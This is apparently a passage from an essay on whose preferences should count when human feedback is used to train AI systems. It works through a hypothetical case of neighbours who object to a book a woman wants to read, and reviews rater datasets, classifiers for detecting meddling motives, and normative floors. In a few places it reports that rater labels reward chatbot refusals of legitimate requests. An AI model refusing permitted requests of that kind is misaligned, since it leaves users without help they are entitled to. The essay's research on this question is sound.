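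Later work shows how far pooled scores can depart from average welfare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one group of users strongly favours long summaries, an equally large group strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly favours medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but pooled comparisons rank them first. In another example, raising a third answer's share of the options from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, though nobody's preferences have changed. The paper also shows that no method can learn average values from anonymous comparisons. Linking each comparison to a second one by the same person allows a partial correction.

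Disagreement between raters can also have several causes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations in which raters split evenly between two answers. Anonymous choices look identical in all three. In one, nobody has a settled view and everyone chooses at random. In another, half the raters always choose the first answer and half always choose the second. In the last, everyone would rather not choose, but the form requires it.

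Asking each person the same question twice reveals a lasting split, because people who are evenly split give the same answer both times even though two different people disagree half the time. Letting people abstain reveals how many would rather not choose. Saravanan and colleagues proved that developers can measure the split and the abstentions by using both methods together, and confirmed this on simulated data that fitted their assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues also call for richer feedback than a choice between two answers, as described in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).

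An option to abstain would also let a rater who dislikes the novel, but thinks that Ana's reading is none of his business, decline to choose, much as Sen proposed letting people withdraw their own preferences. But Carl, Dora and Ed want to influence what Ana reads, so they would not abstain. If they were perfectly consistent, developers would record all three as members of the same stable group.

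Where people remain split, Saravanan and colleagues suggest personalising the system. As in a protected domain, each person's ratings would then affect only her own conversations, and nobody would need to know her motives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training reward models to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested the method on data that combined ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and it detected where the two conflicted. The method could also show that people disagree about Ana's request, but it would estimate the same range whether her opponents were all like Carl or all like Ed.

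### Whose request is it?

When Carl rates an answer to Ana's request, he is judging something that affects her life, so if his label expresses a preference, it is an external one. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters' labels typically do not express what the raters would want as users. Developers ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, and the raters apply that standard, much as a flower show judge might give first prize to a rose she would never plant in her own garden.

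If this is right, the wording of the question can partly replace an input filter. Dora could honestly say that answer 1 is more helpful to Ana even if she wishes Ana would not read the book. Even Ed could say so. Developers would then learn what helps Ana without having to find out what Dora and Ed want for her.

But this works only if people can apply the standard without relying on their views about how others should live. "Harmless" meets this condition much less well than "helpful" does. Carl and Dora may both sincerely think the novel is harmful, and Ed can lie.

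Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that weighting all raters equally can cause harm if most of them fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination. They suggest choosing raters whom the harm would affect most directly or even, when disagreement is serious, following the person who objects most strongly. The first suggestion would favour Ana. The second would favour her only as long as she felt most strongly, so Dora would get her way if her objection grew from 3 to 5.

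They also warn against confusing what people want for themselves with what they think is best overall. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a system that could generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers show what they would enjoy, but leave out any legal or moral objections they might have. The stories' authors also have no say unless they happen to be among the raters. As with the stray dogs, counting only personal preferences is safe only if everyone affected gets a say.

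Existing datasets differ in whether people rate answers to their own requests or to someone else's. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to language models about subjects of their choice and rated the answers they received. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised models, explains that participants described their own values and also wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. In DICES, which Google researchers released in 2023, raters instead judge the safety of a chatbot's replies to other people.

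In a dataset like PRISM, only Ana would see and rate the answer to her request, whereas in one like DICES, Carl, Dora and Ed could rate it too. But people can express external preferences even when they rate their own conversations. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion. Someone who marks down an opinionated answer about abortion may want a balanced one for herself, or may think that a chatbot should not give anyone such opinions.

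Some newer studies specify more clearly whose point of view the rater should take. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people which answer they would prefer to receive. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a user and judged which of two answers to a coding request served that user better. They were, in effect, trying to judge as Ben would. But they had only the description, so they could not check their judgements against what a real user wanted.

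*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines Community Alignment, a dataset whose participants got the same instructions as PRISM's for starting conversations about values. They chose among four answers from one model, which developers had asked to express diverse values. The dataset records which person made each choice, so researchers can look for patterns in an individual's ratings.

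People may be more restrictive when they judge other people's requests than when they judge their own, and results from Movva and colleagues seem relevant. On LMArena, a website where people compare answers to their own requests, an answer that refused the request was about 31 percentage points less likely to win. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request made an answer about 14 points less likely to win. But developers had told some of the HH-RLHF raters to prefer answers that did not comply with harmful requests, so the contrast may come from those instructions. A fairer test would show the same answers to the people who made the requests and to strangers, and ask both groups the same question.

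### What researchers can find in the labels

Movva and colleagues also developed a way to find which qualities people favour in a dataset's answers without deciding in advance what to look for. Their program represents the difference in meaning between two answers as a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks such lists down into a few recognisable features, finds differences that recur across the dataset. A language model describes each feature in words, and a statistical test shows which features predict people's choices after allowing for the length of the answers. On average across seven datasets, predictions based on these features achieved 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance.

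However, the features describe answers, and a feature can predict choices without explaining them. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability made an answer about 34 percentage points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the conversations, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the person had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In Ana's case, a feature such as "declines to help find a book" would predict the choices of Carl, Dora and Ed equally well.

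Several other projects examine preferences at this level. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures whether datasets reward traits such as politeness and verbosity. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that a small set of preferences can describe the choices in such datasets, despite variation between topics. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds readable features into the reward model, so developers can trace a score to a few of them. Tools like these could show Ana's developers that their model rewards refusals, but not why raters preferred them.

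*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) comes closer to recording reasons. It tracked how people read the answers and asked whether they had chosen one because it was more helpful, accurate or concise, because it was less harmful, or for some other reason. People who reread the text agreed with each other more often, while those who went back and forth between the answers disagreed more. But Carl and Dora could both choose "less harmful", and so could Ed if he wanted to hide his malice. No option on the list records whether the rater was trying to follow the user's wishes.

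Developers can still correct some choices without knowing why people made them. Movva and colleagues found LMArena comparisons where people preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of those labels. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would score 25 per cent) without hurting its overall performance. Ana's developers could find labels that favour refusing to help adults get legal books, and remove or reverse them. But this would overrule both Carl and Ed, and the developers would have to decide themselves which refusals were wrong.

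### Asking about Ana more than once

To learn about motives, developers could start by recording the rater's relation to the user. Ana's label concerns her own life. A label from a two-year-old's mother may deserve more weight than a stranger's, since the child cannot judge the answer himself.

They could also collect the user's own rating of the same answers. If a rater usually agrees with users, including users whose tastes she does not share, she is probably trying to give people what they want. If she disagrees with them only about certain books, she may be more like Dora. Ed would be harder to recognise because his malice is directed at Ana, and his ratings of answers to anyone else might look normal.

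The most useful addition would be to run the wants probe and the facts probe on raters, using three versions of Ana's request. In the first, she wants help getting the novel. In the second, her book club has chosen it and she wants help getting out of reading it. The third repeats the first but gives raters convincing evidence that the book is harmless. For each version, raters choose between helping her and declining.

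| Person | She wants to read it | She wants to avoid it | She wants to read it and it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Help | Help | Help |
| Carl | Decline | Help | Help |
| Dora | Decline | Help | Decline |
| Ed | Decline | Decline | Decline |

If everyone belonged to one of these four types and nobody made mistakes, developers could count the people of each type even from anonymous labels. The number of people like Ed is the number who decline the second request. The number like Dora is the number who decline the third request minus the number who decline the second. The number like Carl is the difference between the numbers who decline the first and third. These counts would be enough to correct the total for Ana's request, but developers would need three versions of every request they wanted to correct.

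The calculation fails if some raters are like Fay, who thinks everyone should read the novel. She would help with the first and third requests but decline the second, so developers who counted the people declining the second would mistake her for an Ed. If they linked each person's three labels, they could recognise Fay because nobody else has her pattern. They would also know which labels came from Dora, though they could not assume she would treat every other user as she treats Ana.

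Mistakes make this much harder. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same answer on both occasions in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. We would expect that rate if each label had an independent one-in-five chance of differing from the rater's settled preference, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At that error rate, all three of a person's labels would be right only about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). Asking for each label three times and taking the majority would raise this to about 72 per cent, but every rater would have to answer nine questions about one request. Some would remember their earlier answers, and others would work out what the questions were for.

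## Can a filter rely on the reasons people give?

Developers could avoid these long questionnaires by asking people to explain their preferences in a sentence or two and having a language model sort the explanations. In Ana's case, Carl might write that the novel gives people nightmares and that Ana already sleeps badly. Dora might write that nobody should read such a book. If officials count Carl's protective preference and exclude Dora's and Ed's, the total is +2, as it was with the two probes, and Ana reads the novel.

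Carl and Dora gave the same answer to a two-option question, so their written reasons add information that their choices don't. But the filter works only if people report their reasons honestly and the classifier labels them correctly.

### Recognising a motive in writing

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether people or language models can tell meddling from altruism in written statements. The closest evidence is about telling hostile from benevolent sexism, which is a little like telling Ed from Carl. Hostile sexism degrades women or tries to control them, while benevolent sexism restricts them by praising or protecting them. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) applied this distinction, which the psychologists Glick and Fiske drew in 1996, to House of Commons speeches about women's political rights.

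Two researchers each spent about 40 hours labelling the same 300 speeches, and they often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.30 for hostile sexism and 0.27 for benevolent sexism. The researchers then settled their differences by discussion. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the final labels with kappas of 0.54 and 0.46, respectively. About four in five of the model's flags matched the final labels, but it found fewer than half of the speeches that the researchers had flagged.

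Relying on stated reasons can be hard because they may not be sincere. In 1912 the MP Hugh Law said he was a convinced supporter of votes for women, but that Irish women were not asking for the vote and he would not deny it to them once they did. If he meant it, he was following women's wishes, as Ben follows Ana's. The researchers thought he was trying to appease the other side and labelled him an opponent. Claude labelled his position mixed.

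Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared how well three language models and nearly 700 human annotators identified five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in more than 100,000 texts. The models missed far fewer concerns than people did, on average 19.4 per cent of those present against 52.7 per cent. But they were also more likely to report a concern that was absent, at 16.1 per cent against 10.1. There was no answer key, so Skorski and Landowska estimated the right answers statistically from everybody's labels. Even a model that did this task perfectly could not use it to tell Ben from Carl, since both could write about caring for Ana.

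People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave both groups 500 short moral cases. Three leading models matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time. For some cases, people and models also picked the principles that made an act wrong, such as harm or a broken promise. The overlap between two readers is the number of principles both picked divided by the number either picked. On everyday cases, it averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, and only 0.42 between two people.

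In one of the cases, a driver says he need not pay a toll because he stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators labelled it irrelevant to the toll, while every model labelled it morally wrong. A classifier could likewise reach the same verdicts as officials on Carl and Dora, but for a reason that gives the wrong answer about the next neighbour.

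Having people check the model's work may not reveal such problems. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), nine people reviewed moral labels that a language model had proposed for posts about vaccination. Their agreement was 0.979 out of a maximum of 1. But they were approving or correcting suggestions, so the figure doesn't show that they would have chosen the same labels independently.

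### What a fairly accurate filter removes

Suppose a public consultation receives 10,000 statements, 15 per cent of them meddling, and a classifier correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind. It removes 1,350 of the 1,500 meddling statements and lets 150 pass. It also wrongly removes 850 of the 8,500 other statements, which make up about 39 per cent of all the statements it removes.

The mistakes add up because acceptable statements are much more common than meddling ones. If only 5 per cent of the statements were meddling, 68 per cent of the removals would be mistakes. To reduce the share of mistaken removals to 10 per cent in the original example, the classifier would have to classify about 98 per cent of acceptable statements correctly while still catching 90 per cent of the meddling ones.

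The next table also shows what would happen at the average error rates Skorski and Landowska found. Their task was different, so these rows are only a rough guide to how a real filter might perform.

| Error rates | Meddling statements removed | Meddling statements that pass | Other statements removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on each kind | 1,350 | 150 | 850 | 39% |
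| Language models' average | 1,209 | 291 | 1,369 | 53% |
| Human annotators' average | 710 | 790 | 859 | 55% |

Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, had the same problem with a real detector. They trained a small language model to find patronising passages about vulnerable groups in news articles. About 10 per cent of the passages were patronising. Their best version found about half of these, and more than two-fifths of the passages it flagged were not patronising. Larger models would probably do better. An earlier version labelled every passage acceptable, so it was right about 90 per cent of the time but found no patronising passages. Similarly, a filter that removed none of the 10,000 statements would be 85 per cent accurate, so officials should ask for both error rates instead of a single accuracy figure.

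They should also ask whose statements the filter removes by mistake. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) warns that misclassifying criticism of sexism as sexism may penalise people who challenge abuse. A filter for meddling could similarly remove a statement by a neighbour who writes that people have no business telling Ana what to read. The neighbour wants other people to behave differently and may sound as stern as Dora, but her preference follows Ana's wishes.

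### Once people know the rule

These calculations assume that everybody writes honestly. Suppose Dora learns that officials count protective preferences and exclude moralistic ones. She writes that she is worried about what the novel will do to Ana. If officials believe her, the total falls from +2 to −1, and the community bans the book. If Ed copies her, the total falls to −2, the same as without a filter.

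The same thing could happen in the consultation. Suppose half of the 1,500 meddlers disguise their reasons so well that the classifier treats their statements like acceptable ones. It then removes 675 statements from the honest meddlers and 75 from the disguised ones, so 750 meddling statements pass instead of 150. It still removes 850 acceptable statements, which are now 53 per cent of all removals. If every meddler does this, 1,350 meddling statements pass and 85 per cent of the removals are mistakes.

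Even a simple disguise can work. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) examines moralising in German texts, defined as appealing to moral values to support a demand. Of the passages that people and models largely agreed were moralising, 90 per cent contained many moral words, compared with 25 per cent of those they agreed were not. When models missed a moralising passage, it was usually because they had missed the demand, especially if the writer only implied it.

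Dora could therefore improve her chances by describing her worries without using "wrong" or "should". Ben might do worse than Dora if he wrote that Ana has a right to her freedom and that stopping her would be unjust. A classifier that relies on moral vocabulary will confuse moralising with meddling.

Parliament's history is consistent with people changing how they justify themselves. Khursheed and colleagues found hostile sexism in 60 per cent of the sexist speeches from 1870 to 1899, but in only 27 to 30 per cent after 1929. Benevolent sexism stayed at 74 to 83 per cent throughout. (A speech can contain both.) They suggest that open hostility became socially unacceptable before paternalism did. We can't tell from the speeches how many MPs had changed their minds and how many only their wording. But Dora has a stronger incentive to change her wording than an MP in 1930, who faced only social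 pressure, because her preference counts for nothing unless she gives an acceptable reason.

Officials also cannot assume that everyone who starts talking about harm is pretending, because people who condemn an act often sincerely believe it has a victim.

### Holding people to their reasons

Officials could ask follow-up questions. For instance, they could use the facts probe and ask Dora whether she would drop her objection if the novel turned out to be harmless. If she says yes, she may be lying, but officials can hold her to the answer by counting her −3 only when there is evidence of harm. Without some such consequence, follow-up questions will not help for long, because people will learn which answers to give and campaign groups will circulate them.

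Another possibility is to count every protective preference in proportion to how likely officials think the harm is. Let p be that likelihood, from 0 to 1. If Carl and Dora both say they are protecting Ana, and officials exclude Ed, the total is

4 + 1 − 3p − 3p = 5 − 6p.

Ana reads the novel unless p is at least 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Dora gains little from her disguise if the danger is imaginary. But a larger number of neighbours can make up for weak evidence. With ten neighbours like Carl and Dora, the total is 5 − 30p, so a likelihood of 17 per cent is enough to ban the book.

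Requiring evidence can also silence people who turn out to be right. If nobody has studied the book's effects, Carl cannot prove anything, even if he has seen it upset three of his friends. Officials would have to decide how much proof to expect from an ordinary neighbour, and a high standard would favour people who can afford experts.

Officials could instead give more weight to Ana's own answer. If they double it, the total is 8 + 1 − 3 − 3 = +3, and she reads the novel even though they believed Dora. But two more neighbours who claim to be protecting her would bring the total down to −3. Enough such neighbours could outweigh any fixed multiple, just as enough of Harsanyi's haters could always outvote their victims.

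The disguise becomes pointless only if Ana can refuse protection altogether, as she could with the kind of say Cederborg proposes. Once she declined Carl's and Dora's protection, the total would be +5 whatever reasons they gave. This works well for Ana, but it makes the classifier unnecessary, and officials would still have to examine the reasons of adults who speak for a two-year-old. And if Ana depends on her neighbours, they may press her to say she welcomes their concern.

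### How public consultations screen what people say

Real projects that collect public views about AI have used simpler screens. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. They then trained a language model on the principles that won. Moderators cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and statements that were hateful, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand.

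This screen would catch Ed if he was rude about Ana but let Dora through if she was polite. The moderators were not looking for meddling, and participants did not have to give reasons. The moderators did remove a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which is a wish to police other people's conduct. But they removed it because a new principle would not give the chatbot any means of reporting anyone.

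The votes provided a second screen. Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. For each statement, they estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two estimates. They kept statements that scored above about 0.72, which they chose so that the public's list would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing one. They would keep a statement that 86 per cent of each group supports, because it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74, but not one that 95 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other support, because it scores about 0.67.

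This stops the larger group from imposing a principle that the smaller one strongly opposes, but it doesn't stop meddling that both groups favour. If most people in each group disapproved of Ana's novel, a principle against helping her get it would pass. The targets of a prejudice may also be too few to form a group, as the minority was in Williams's example.

Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe and Oliver Klingefjord, who had earlier proposed collecting people's values in a "moral graph", wanted systems to keep more of the reasoning behind a preference. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), they and many co-authors argue that records of choices mix people's values with impulses, addictions, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts work before friends may be ambitious or giving in to pressure, and the record looks the same in both cases. They propose "thick models of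 value", which would represent what people care about, why, and how their values support one another. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

Such a model could help officials see how Carl's objection depends on Ana's health. But separating values from other signals would not distinguish Carl's objection from Dora's. Dora's belief that nobody should read the novel may be one of her deepest values, while Ana may just want a good story. A system that gave priority to values over tastes could therefore favour Dora.

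Edelman and colleagues also point out that anyone who launders preferences has to bring in judgements from outside those preferences. For example, a rule that counts only well-informed preferences requires someone to decide what being well informed means, just as a rule against meddling requires someone to decide what meddling is.

### A fixed floor

It may be more honest to state such judgements openly. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train AI systems for competence, limited by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, rather than to match people's actual preferences. Developers could adapt a system to local customs and values only where this did not violate these four commitments, which Kazeev and Phan call a floor.

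They accept that the floor would exclude many real preferences. They cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and a finding that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe parents must use physical punishment to raise a child properly. They also estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. In their view, a system that faithfully represented everyone's values would have to endorse such views wherever they were common.

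A fixed floor has an advantage over a filter on reasons, because rewording a preference doesn't change what the system would have to do to satisfy it. If Dora wants a chatbot to say falsely that the novel causes madness, the system will refuse whatever her motive is.

But these four commitments may not exclude meddling. If Dora asks only that the chatbot decline to help Ana, it can do so accurately and honestly. The community could ban the book with a law applied predictably to everyone. This might satisfy the rule of law as Kazeev and Phan define it, since they require rules to be predictable and impersonal but don't require them to be just. They say that their commitments keep an AI system from endorsing domestic violence, yet they report that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. Evidence that hitting harms children counts against a parent's belief that it is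 good for them, but not against a belief that they deserve it.

Kazeev and Phan allow local variation where no outside standard shows that one side is right. Whether Ana may read a harmless novel that her neighbours consider immoral seems to be such a question. They would often have a system present the range of reasonable views on these questions, which might help Ana decide whether to read the novel but would not settle whether she is allowed to. To protect her, the floor would need a further commitment, such as leaving people free in their own lives, and that commitment could not be checked against facts as accuracy can.

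### Who decides what counts as meddling?

The result depends heavily on who writes the definition and who applies it. Becker and colleagues gave students, experts on their project and language models the same detailed instructions for finding moralising passages. The students flagged 23 to 24 per cent of 150 passages, the experts 38 per cent and the models 59 per cent. Becker and colleagues think the experts flagged more than the students because the project's definition is broader than the everyday one and the experts had spent longer working with it. If the same happened with meddling, an official who switched from students to models could more than double the number of preferences removed without changing the rule.

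The backgrounds of the people who label examples can also affect their labels. Machidon and colleagues note that their five annotators share a broadly Central European background, so their majority view is not a universal standard. In the parliamentary study, the two researchers disagreed about whether a 1941 speech by Ernest Bevin, the minister who had excluded married women from compulsory military service, showed protective sexism. They eventually agreed that it was sexist, but many people at the time, including many married women, may have thought it considerate.

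Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of their floor with its reasons, and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. A definition of meddling should at least meet that standard, but being open to challenge does not make it neutral. If the majority can rewrite the definition, Dora's friends can change it so that their own objections don't count as meddling. Otherwise, a smaller group has decided which of everyone else's preferences will count.

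Kazeev and Phan also face the objection that their floor reflects a particular Western tradition. They concede that their defence comes from within a tradition, but reply that each commitment refers to something other than popular opinion. Accuracy, for example, depends on the facts, and competence on results. This reply doesn't work for meddling, because whether a preference is meddling depends partly on whose life it is about, and people disagree about which matters belong to one person's life rather than another's.

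A father who hits his son for misbehaving may regard discipline as his family's private business and call the neighbours who object meddlers. Under the definition used here, the father is the meddler because he ignores the boy's wishes, and the neighbours are not, because they want what the boy wants. This result depends on treating the boy as a separate person whose wishes matter, which the father may dispute.

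Marriage raises a similar problem between adults. Suppose a young woman wants to marry a man her uncle dislikes. The uncle's preference against the marriage is meddling if marriage concerns only the couple, but it is partly about his own life if marriage joins two families that will share a house and look after each other in old age. Officials have to choose between these views of marriage before they can classify his preference, and they cannot settle that choice by reading his reasons more carefully.

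They could let the young woman decide how much say her family has. This would suit both a woman who wants her uncle to choose for her and one who does not, so it leaves room for different ways of living. However, it would not be neutral towards an uncle who believes the decision was never hers to give away.
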